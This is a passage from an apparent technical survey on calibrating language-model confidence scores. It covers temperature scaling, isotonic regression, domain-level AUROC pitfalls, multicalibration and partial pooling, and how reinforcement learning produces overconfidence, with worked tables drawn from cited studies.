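The loss is positive unless the two accuracies are equal, in which case it is zero, so no rule of this kind can add resolution. For example, merging B's two groups loses 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, all the resolution B had. This applies to the true accuracy at each exact confidence level. A published resolution figure can still rise slightly after a correction, because the correction moves answers between the bins used to measure resolution.

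A strictly increasing rule maps higher confidences to higher scores, so it preserves their order and doesn't change AUROC. Temperature scaling of a single confidence is such a rule, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive. If a model were reliably more confident in its wrong answers, the fitted a would be negative, which would reverse the order and change an AUROC of 0.3 to 0.7. The resolution would stay the same, because the original confidences already separated right answers from wrong ones.

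Most losses of signal come from ties. Histogram binning gives the same number to everything in a bin, and isotonic regression does the same along each flat stretch of its curve. In a scikit-learn bug report copied in Lightrun's *Isotonic calibration changes rank-based test metrics values*, a user traced a change in AUROC to these ties. Rounding also creates ties, as does clipping at 0 or 1. If the 30 most confident labelled answers all happen to be right, isotonic regression gives everything in that range a confidence of exactly 1, which erases any order there. One later mistake in that range then makes the logarithmic score infinite.

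In the extreme case, every answer gets the base rate as its confidence score. Histogram binning with a single bin does this, as does Platt scaling with the slope *a* set to 0. Either would make forecaster B's forecasts the same as forecaster A's.

### When merging helps

Suppose a labelled set has four equal-sized groups of answers, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the answers at 0.8 are less accurate than those at 0.7.

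| Confidence | Accuracy on the labelled set | After isotonic regression | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Isotonic regression merges the two middle groups by giving both a score of 0.65. Resolution falls slightly, from 0.0219 to 0.0206, but the Brier score still improves from 0.210 to 0.199 because the calibration error disappears. AUROC rises from 0.657 to 0.671, since a tie is better than the wrong order. Histogram binning instead swaps the order of the two groups, which keeps all the resolution and raises AUROC to 0.685.

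Those figures are for the labelled set, where histogram binning is bound to look good. On new answers, the better method depends on whether the reversal is real. With 20 answers per group, the middle groups have 14 and 12 right. If both had a true accuracy of 0.65, a reversal at least this large would occur about 31% of the time. In that case, merging removes noise that histogram binning would pass on to every future answer. With 1,000 answers per group, counts of 700 and 600 right would almost never differ this much by chance, and merging would discard a real difference.

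A model that verbalises its confidence might write "0.8" as a stock reply to questions that confuse it, and "0.7" only after weighing its answer. The answers marked 0.7 could then be more accurate than those marked 0.8. Isotonic regression can't represent that pattern, because it assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

### A temperature of 47.9

A strictly increasing rule can preserve the order of confidence scores and still leave numbers that are awkward to use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. One of the models had been rewarded in training for correct answers but not for honest confidence. It was severely overconfident on MedQA, where its accuracy was a little under 60%. On another set of questions, its average stated confidence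 was 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

The best temperature for the medical questions was about 47.9. It squeezed the confidences the model actually stated, which ran from 0.5 to 1.0, into a band from about 0.50 to 0.62. The formula gives these values:

| Stated confidence | After scaling | Rounded to two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.504 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.507 | 0.51 |
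| 0.90 | 0.511 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.515 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.524 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | about 0.62 | 0.62 |

At full precision, the scaled scores keep their original order, so the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve don't change. A program that stores or displays confidence as a whole percentage would lose most of that order, because rounding to two decimals merges the original scores 0.80 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.99. Rounding to one decimal turns every original score up to 0.99 into 0.5.

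The jump at the top of the table is partly due to how software handles a confidence of exactly 1. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so a program has to substitute a number just below 1 before it can divide by T. The reported 0.62 corresponds to a substitute about one ten-billionth below 1. With a substitute of 0.999, the same T would give 0.54.

Scaling also breaks thresholds fixed in advance. Suppose a hospital accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.75. Before scaling, it would accept every answer that the model rated 0.8 or higher, but after scaling it would accept none.

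The second result reflects the model's accuracy better. Luo and colleagues wanted 75% of accepted answers to be right, but on the 1,272 questions they used for choosing thresholds, even the answers with a stated confidence of 1.00 were right only 66.6% of the time. The uncorrected threshold of 0.75 therefore implied an accuracy that the model couldn't reach at any cutoff. Someone who had found by trial that 0.9 was a useful cutoff could still accept the same answers by putting 0.9 through the same formula and using the result, 0.511. Scaling left the accuracy of the top group at 66.6%, so Luo and colleagues turned to training a model that ranks its answers better.

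### Confidence with nothing to preserve

In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a model tuned on medical data, to classify about 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. It was right on 40.6% of them and stated the same confidence for 96%. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.499, about chance level for ranking right answers above wrong ones, so a rule that preserves the order of the scores would have almost no useful order to keep.

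The fitted temperature was 200, which moved nearly every score to about 0.5. The ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, but the scores were as useless for finding errors as before. The remaining calibration error arises because temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to the 0.4 that would match the accuracy. Platt scaling could, but the resulting scores would be like those of forecaster A.

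When a model gives high confidence to everything and is wrong more than half the time, there is no best temperature, because each increase moves the scores closer to 0.5 and improves the fit. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a study of confidence in AI agents, caps the temperature at 15 when there is no best value. For MedGemma, changing the prompt helped far more than any temperature did. One restructured set of instructions made the model's stated confidence useful for deciding which images to send to a specialist.

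Between these extremes, a model can have low calibration error even when its confidence scores carry very little information. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports the confidence bins for two models after temperature scaling. Jais's confidences on 98% of the 2,464 Arabic test questions fall into just two bins, with averages of 0.27 and 0.33. Qwen's confidences on English questions spread over seven bins, from 0.29 to 0.83. The last three columns below are calculated from those bins.

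| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE | Resolution | Share of uncertainty removed by sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.024 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.055 | 0.040 | 16% |

Jais has less than half the calibration error but only about a tenth of the resolution. The two sets of questions differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

### How temperature scaling can reorder cases

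With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order of cases ranked by confidence, where confidence is the probability of the leading option. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example with two cases and three options each in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
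| Case 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Case 2 | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In case 1, the leading option has two moderately likely alternatives. In case 2, it has one alternative that is almost as likely and one that is very unlikely. The confidence at temperature T is 1 / (1 + Σ rⱼ^(1/T)), where rⱼ is the probability of alternative j divided by that of the leading option. Raising the temperature moves every ratio closer to 1. The larger ratio in case 2 is already near 1 and rises only slightly, while both ratios in case 1 rise a lot, so the confidence in case 1 drops below the confidence in case 2.

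This is consistent with the argument about resolution, because the rule here uses the whole list of probabilities, not just the confidence. It can give different confidences to two cases with the same top probability, so it can add a little information or lose some. With only two options, the top probability determines the other one, so no swap can happen.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps affect almost no inputs, since two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This reasoning seems insufficient, because two cases swap ranks if their confidence curves cross anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature, which could happen to many pairs. Still, they cite earlier work in which the swaps improved the ranking only slightly, and in their own experiments temperature scaling barely changed the quality of the ranking.

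### Calibration and the detection of errors

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the gap between calibration and error detection before language models became the main focus of the subject. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular calibration methods help users spot a classifier's mistakes and reported that most were useless or harmful.

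The table shows some of their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Mixup | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| Label smoothing | not given here | 81.9% |
| Focal loss | 1.6% | 90.7% |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing trains it to give the right class slightly less than full probability. Both lower the network's confidence, but Zhu and colleagues found that much of the reduction was on images the network had classified correctly. The confidences of right and wrong answers then overlapped more, even though average confidence moved closer to the accuracy. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, improved calibration on this network and barely reduced AUROC, though it reduced AUROC more on other networks.

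The calibration methods that hurt error detection in this paper all change how the network trains, so they produce a different network with different mistakes. The paper therefore doesn't prove that calibration hurts error detection in general, though people sometimes cite it that way. Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which doesn't change the network. A temperature fitted on separate data made error detection slightly worse, and one fitted on the test images themselves improved it by a negligible amount. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about increasing rules.

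Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 analysis explains where the remaining loss comes from. They study selective classifiers, which answer only when confidence passes a threshold, and compare them with an imaginary one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. Take 100 answers of which 60 are right, and accept half of them. Perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy. Forecaster B reaches 90% and forecaster A 60%, so their gaps are 10 and 40 points. For any share of accepted answers, the paper proves a bound:

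gap ≤ inherent noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling noise + other slack

Inherent noise covers questions that nobody could answer reliably from the information given. Model limits cover how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Sampling noise comes from testing on a finite number of cases, and the last term covers imperfect training and changes in the data. The ranking error compares the average chance of being right among the answers that most deserve acceptance with the average among those the classifier actually accepts. An increasing rule keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier accepts the same answers as before at any given acceptance rate, and the rule can't reduce this error.

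Their experiments fit the theory. On three image networks, temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks improved both. Results were similar for the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests. The average can reorder cases because it reflects whether the networks agree, which a single network's confidence does not show.

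However, a large gap can come from noise rather than poor ranking. Gemma's total gap was 0.316 on the noisiest quarter of one test's questions and 0.018 on the easiest quarter. If each answer in B's upper group truly had a 0.9 chance of being right, B's 10-point gap would be entirely noise, and no reordering could close it. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking has room to improve.

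The paper first groups isotonic regression and histogram binning with the rules that preserve order, but then advises against binning because it destroys the order within each bin. The second statement is accurate, and isotonic regression also destroys order wherever its curve is flat.

### The case for simple rules

A uniform correction is still useful. It adds no resolution, but it makes a threshold such as the two thirds in the previous section correspond to an actual probability, which a ranking alone can't do.

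Simple rules also need few labels. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two. The scikit-learn documentation warns against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled cases, because its steps then follow the noise. Estimating even one number takes some data, though. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted a temperature of 0.47 to one group of 25 items, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.88. The whole interval is below 1, so the model was evidently underconfident on that group. But in a choice between two options, a temperature of 0.88 would raise a confidence of 0.7 to only 0.72, while a temperature of 0.20 would raise it to 0.99.

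More flexible rules often don't improve calibration enough to justify their extra parameters. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling, the simplest method they tested, was often the most effective. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which presents a Turkish model that chooses among fixed options, compared a single temperature with a different one for each type of question. The developers had decided to use the simpler form unless a more complex one was clearly better on separate data, and they chose a single temperature of 1.26.

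In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for simplicity. Using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, they compared one fitted temperature with a form of Platt scaling that has two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and with a small added network that chooses a new temperature for each token. The single temperature gave better results than either. They argue that the per-token temperatures partly overfit to filler words, which are frequent and easy to predict but carry little of an answer's meaning.

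In Lamb and colleagues' study, the single temperature also improved discrimination. Scaling existing confidence scores can't add information, but they change the token probabilities before the model writes its answers. They then sample ten answers, group them by meaning and compute a confidence for each group. A new temperature produces different samples and groups, so the resulting confidence is a new measurement that can contain information the old one lacked.

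Simple rules can fail when the new cases differ from the labelled ones. For an early version of the Turkish model, the fitted temperature raised calibration error from 0.027 to 0.045 on support questions absent from its training. The developers suspect that the temperature corrected for mild overconfidence that the model didn't show on these questions, but they computed no margin of error for the increase.

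*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a larger failure. The researchers fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clear images, which cut the calibration error there from 0.090 to 0.002. The figures suggest that the model stated a confidence of about 0.90 on these images and was right about 99% of the time, so raising its confidence to 0.99 was correct. On very dark images, the model still stated a nearly constant confidence but seems to have been right only about a quarter of the time. Applying the same temperature to these images raised its confidence further and increased the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

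## Calibration across domains and groups

A correction that uses only the confidence score can miss errors that differ between subjects. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions and 100 law questions, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 95% of the mathematics questions and 65% of the law questions, so its ECE is 0.15 in each subject. Over all 200 questions it is right 80% of the time, so its underconfidence in mathematics and overconfidence in law cancel out, and its pooled ECE is 0.

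All four methods in the previous section would leave the 0.8 unchanged. A correction that also uses the subject as an input can replace it with 0.95 for mathematics and 0.65 for law.

| | 0.8 for every answer | Corrected by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| ECE within each subject | 0.15 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.5 | 0.73 |
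| AUROC within each subject | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adjusting confidence by subject can add resolution because the subject is new information, whereas no rule that uses only the confidence can. Someone with time to check 100 of the 200 answers can check the law answers and find 35 of the 40 errors, compared with about 20 if they chose at random. For someone who asks only law questions, the correction makes the confidence more accurate but doesn't help them choose which answers to check.

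*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite errors of this kind in a preregistered study across diverse tests. Confidence exceeded accuracy on average, with the greatest overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. A temperature fitted on a mixture of those tests would lower confidence on all of them and worsen the underconfidence on the easy ones.

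### High AUROC from differences in difficulty

In the table, pooled AUROC rises to 0.73 even though every answer within a subject still has the same confidence. Xia and colleagues simulated the same effect with questions of varying difficulty. The effect grows with the difference in difficulty. If a model is right on 95 of 100 easy questions and 15 of 100 hard ones, a score that gives 0.95 to every easy question and 0.15 to every hard one has a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

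*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the mathematics and law example, λ is 0.43, the AUROC within groups is 0.5 and the AUROC between groups is 0.91. With smaller groups, λ shrinks and the pooled AUROC reflects almost only differences between groups. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds that when each question is a group, 99% of the pairs join answers to different questions. One score in that study had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 among answers to the same question.

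*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an even starker case among AI agents that work through tasks in many steps. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used the record of the current attempt had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks.

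Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a second score has an AUROC of 0.80 on the easy questions and 0.80 on the hard ones, and that right answers have the same distribution of scores in both sets, and so do wrong answers. Its pooled AUROC is then also 0.80, so it looks worse than the score that depended only on which set a question came from.

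However, confidence can reflect more than difficulty. When *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions of equal measured difficulty, verbalised confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models.

A pooled AUROC can also hide a domain where confidence does not predict correctness. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.781 and 0.891 on two medical tests. On a third, MedXpertQA, where accuracy was about 15%, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the best correction raised AUROC by 0.001. Stronger models did not reliably solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.408, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% correctly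 and had an AUROC of 0.614.

### Which figures to report

A pooled ECE and Brier score apply only to the mix of questions they were measured on. If the model from the opening example gets mostly law questions next month, its pooled ECE will rise even though the model has not changed. A useful report also gives the number of answers, accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC for each domain. It should also name the worst domain, because an average over domains can hide it.

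In an October 2026 audit, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested models that read a text and return a probability for each option a user supplies. The task was to choose which of five descriptions fitted a short request. For one model, Laya multilingual, Brom fitted a temperature on 1,000 Portuguese requests and tested it on another 1,000. The correction reduced overall ECE from 0.110 to 0.045, but the median ECE across types of request was 0.142, and the ECE for requests about dates and times was 0.312.

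Some of that difference comes from sample size, because chance inflates ECE more when each bin holds fewer answers. Brom used 15 bins and included types with as few as 30 requests, so noise could account for much of the median. The 0.312 figure is probably also too high, since the worst of many noisy estimates tends to be inflated by chance. Brom acknowledges the bias but considers the difference large enough to justify checking calibration by group.

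A researcher can estimate how much of a domain's ECE is noise by keeping the stated confidences, simulating outcomes with exactly those probabilities many times, and computing the ECE of each simulation. The real ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is well above the simulated ones. The signed difference between average confidence and accuracy is also worth reporting. It puts the whole domain in one bin, so noise affects it much less, although opposite errors at different confidence levels can cancel out.

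Brom also reports a result that doesn't depend on bins. He used English requests to set a confidence threshold for Jev, a commercial model, at which at least 95% of accepted answers should be right. The threshold reliably met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages or regional versions of them). The next section covers whether confidence carries over better when a model learns it in training.

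AUROC by domain also needs caution, because accurate models make few errors from which to estimate it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 frontier models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sorted the subjects into six domains. The median number of errors for a model in a domain was 20. When the researchers split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs in the two halves correlated at 0.87, but the median correlation for a single model's profile across the six domains was only 0.16. Showing that a model judges its own answers better in law than in science would take far more than 20 errors per domain.

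### Calibration of frontier models on a hard test

Published calibration figures for frontier models usually combine results from all domains. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale Labs built with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, and models state their confidence in each answer. Its leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

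An encyclopedia article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's figures by model for February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

In late November 2026, the most accurate system on Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up was less accurate, at 46.5%, but better calibrated, with an error of 20 points. When the test first came out, accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points were typical. These figures may not describe the newest models, since Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

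The way the questions were chosen makes overconfidence more likely. Contributors could submit a question only if several frontier models failed it, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. The research group FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a question whose answer key is wrong counts as overconfident.

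The results therefore don't carry over to other tests. On ConfidenceBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident. A single figure for dozens of subjects also can't show whether a model is well calibrated in any particular subject.

### Finding miscalibration without predefined groups

A model may be miscalibrated on groups of questions that don't match convenient categories such as subject or language. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibrated regions using only questions, confidences and outcomes. For each answer they compute the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. A single residual is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated answer at 0.8 has a residual of either 0.2 or −0.8, so they average the residuals of similar questions. A positive average indicates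 underconfidence and a negative one overconfidence.

The difficulty is deciding which questions are similar. The researchers take the model's hidden state at the end of each question and train a small network to rearrange these states so that questions with similar calibration errors lie close together. Training favours arrangements where the average error in each neighbourhood is far from zero, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same neighbourhood largely cancel out. The network could meet this goal by isolating every question and memorising its residual, so training also penalises neighbourhoods with too few members.

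In a simulation with three clusters of cases and errors in opposite directions, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true miscalibration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 models on four benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, a set of medical exam questions called MedMCQA, and HH-RLHF, where the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. These were base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worst region's calibration error was at least 0.06 above the overall error. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average.

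A search for bad regions will find some by chance. To see how many, the researchers shuffled the outcomes used for fitting and repeated the entire search 20 times for each of six combinations. The table gives the difference between the worst region's error and the overall error for four of these combinations.

| Benchmark and model | Real outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
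| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The search itself could account for nearly half of the difference in the Qwen3-8B row, but little or none of the difference in the other three.

The local averages can also be used to raise confidence in underconfident regions and lower it in overconfident ones. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration over all the data, but they were less consistent within the regions and often worsened calibration on questions that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both kinds of region without increasing it elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where miscalibration varied most from question to question.

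This comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the same estimates define the regions and supply the corrections. But the researchers didn't use the test questions' outcomes to fit it, so the improvement is more than memorisation. The method needs many labels and access to hidden states. The smallest of the four datasets had about 12,000 questions, and the researchers used 80% of each dataset for training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present the method mainly as a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't explain why a region is miscalibrated.

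### Multicalibration

When the groups are known but overlap, correcting one at a time may not be enough. A question can be about law, in Portuguese and unusually long all at once. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires calibration in all such groups together. For every group and every band of confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, it requires that

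|accuracy − average confidence| ≤ κ

where κ is a tolerance such as 0.05. Definitions usually exempt combinations of group and band that contain very few answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to groups of prompts and responses. If medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the scores on medical questions on average. Researchers also multicalibrate automated judges, which a later section covers.

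The basic algorithm is a loop:

1. For every combination of group and band, compute the residual, which is accuracy minus average confidence on the labelled set.
2. If a residual is larger than κ in either direction, add it to every confidence in that combination.
3. Repeat with the new confidences until no residual is larger than κ.

A program records the steps and applies them in the same order to each new answer.

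Suppose half the mathematics questions and half the law questions in the opening example are long. The model correctly answers 98% of short mathematics questions, 92% of long ones, 75% of short law questions and 55% of long ones. The groups are mathematics, law, short and long, and κ is 0.05.

| Step | Group and current confidence | Accuracy | New confidence | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
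| Start | | | 0.80 for all | 0.1600 |
| 1 | Mathematics at 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1488 |
| 2 | Law at 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1375 |
| 3 | Long questions at 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1350 |
| 4 | Short questions at 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1325 |

After step 2, both subjects are perfectly calibrated, but the long questions at 0.65 are not. Steps 3 and 4 correct this and separate short law questions from long ones, which adds 0.005 to the resolution. The loop then stops because the remaining residuals in mathematics are only 0.03.

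Each step lowers the squared error for a simple reason. Suppose a combination has residual r and the program adds s to every confidence in it. The average squared error there changes by

s² − 2sr

The change in squared error is lowest when s equals r, where it is −r². If the combination holds a share w of all answers, the Brier score on the labelled set falls by w × r². If a step pushes a confidence below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit lowers the error further. The loop has to end, because each step lowers the Brier score by at least a minimum amount and the score can't go below 0. The guarantee covers squared error but not AUROC, which a step can lower by moving incorrect answers above correct ones.

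The same formula implies that, on new answers, a step of size s helps only if it has the same sign as the true residual r and is less than twice as large. An estimate from a handful of labels can easily fail both conditions.

Multicalibration needs many labels because accuracy has to be estimated separately for each confidence band in each group. Estimating an accuracy near 0.8 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 labelled answers, so a group with answers in ten bands needs about 2,500. If the group makes up 5% of all answers and the labelled set is a random sample, the total is about 50,000. This total doesn't grow in proportion to the number of groups, because each labelled answer counts towards every group it belongs to. But 20 groups with ten bands each make 200 combinations, and about ten of them would fall outside their 95% margins by chance alone. It therefore makes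 sense to set aside some labelled answers to decide when to stop adjusting the confidence scores.

Multicalibration is also harder to achieve with finer groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* points out that if every possible input formed its own group, exact multicalibration would require the true probability for each input. Adjusting the predictor with a few labels cannot recover those probabilities.

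### Partial pooling for small groups

A common alternative is to fit a separate correction for each group. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, cluster documents and their summaries by content, then fit an isotonic regression in each cluster. They argue that a single correction can be too large for some kinds of content and too small for others. With separate fits, however, the correction for a small cluster is based only on that cluster's few cases.

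Partial pooling is a compromise between one correction for everything and a separate one for each group. It draws each group's estimate towards the overall estimate, and draws small groups further:

pooled residual = n / (n + k) × group residual + k / (n + k) × overall residual

Here n is the number of labelled answers in the group. The constant k is the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of the true residuals between groups. If the groups' true residuals are similar, k is large and the overall estimate gets most of the weight.

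In the opening example, the overall residual is 0 and the variance of an outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If true residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 across many subjects, k is 0.16 / 0.01 = 16. For a subject with a confidence of 0.8 and an observed accuracy of 0.95, the corrected confidence then depends on the number of labels.

| Labelled answers | Weight on the subject's own residual | Corrected confidence |
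|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

(An accuracy of exactly 0.95 is impossible with four answers, but the weight is the same for any accuracy.)

With 20 labels per subject, the average squared error of the estimated residual is 0.0100 with no correction, 0.0080 with separate corrections, and 0.0044 with partial pooling. With only four labels per subject, separate corrections raise the error to 0.0400, four times that of no correction, while partial pooling still lowers it slightly, to 0.0080. However, partial pooling corrects too little when a small group has a truly unusual error. If mathematics had only 20 labels, its confidence would stay near 0.88 when it should be 0.95.

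The same approach works for temperatures. Partial pooling would move the previous section's uncertain temperature, fitted to only 25 items, towards the temperature fitted to all the items. This adjustment is usually made on a logarithmic scale.

How much labelled data a group needs also depends on what users do with the scores. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested decision models in English and many other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average but confidence fell by only 1.8. With 500 labelled items per language, separate temperatures reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. The study also set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. Accuracy reached 93.7% with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so most of the benefit came from the first 200.

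Labels can also be wrong more often in one group than in another. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, tested ten models in six languages. On multiple-choice questions scored against the answer key, accuracy was 19.8 points lower in Hindi than in English. An automated judge would have put the difference at 3.8 points, because it marked many wrong answers as correct. A correction fitted to the judge's labels would have left the models far too confident in Hindi.

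Yeom and colleagues also found that discrimination and calibration respond to different changes. On two sets of factual questions, asking for the answer in the language of the question raised AUROC in nearly every model but did not improve calibration. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, average AUROC was 0.889 in English and 0.867 in the other languages, and using a separate temperature or threshold recovered little or none of that loss. At 95% accuracy among accepted answers, the models could accept answers to 85% of English items, 73% of all items and 60% of Tamil items.

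## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

The corrections in the last two sections leave the model unchanged, so they can do little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if the model gives nearly every answer a confidence of 0.95. Training can change which answers receive high confidence, but it also causes much of the overconfidence.

### How training produces overconfidence

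The standard way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Usually a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing has a higher average reward whenever it has any chance of being right. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing discourages the model from overstating it.

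Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argued in 2025 that the tests used to compare models have the same fault. If a test counts only right answers, the best strategy is to guess when in doubt, and developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess. They proposed a different scoring rule, which *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points for some threshold t. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is above t. Ordinary tests set t to 0, so a wrong answer loses nothing. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to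 be right.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its stated confidence uninformative. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which is chance level. Its ECE stayed at about 0.21 on mathematics but rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

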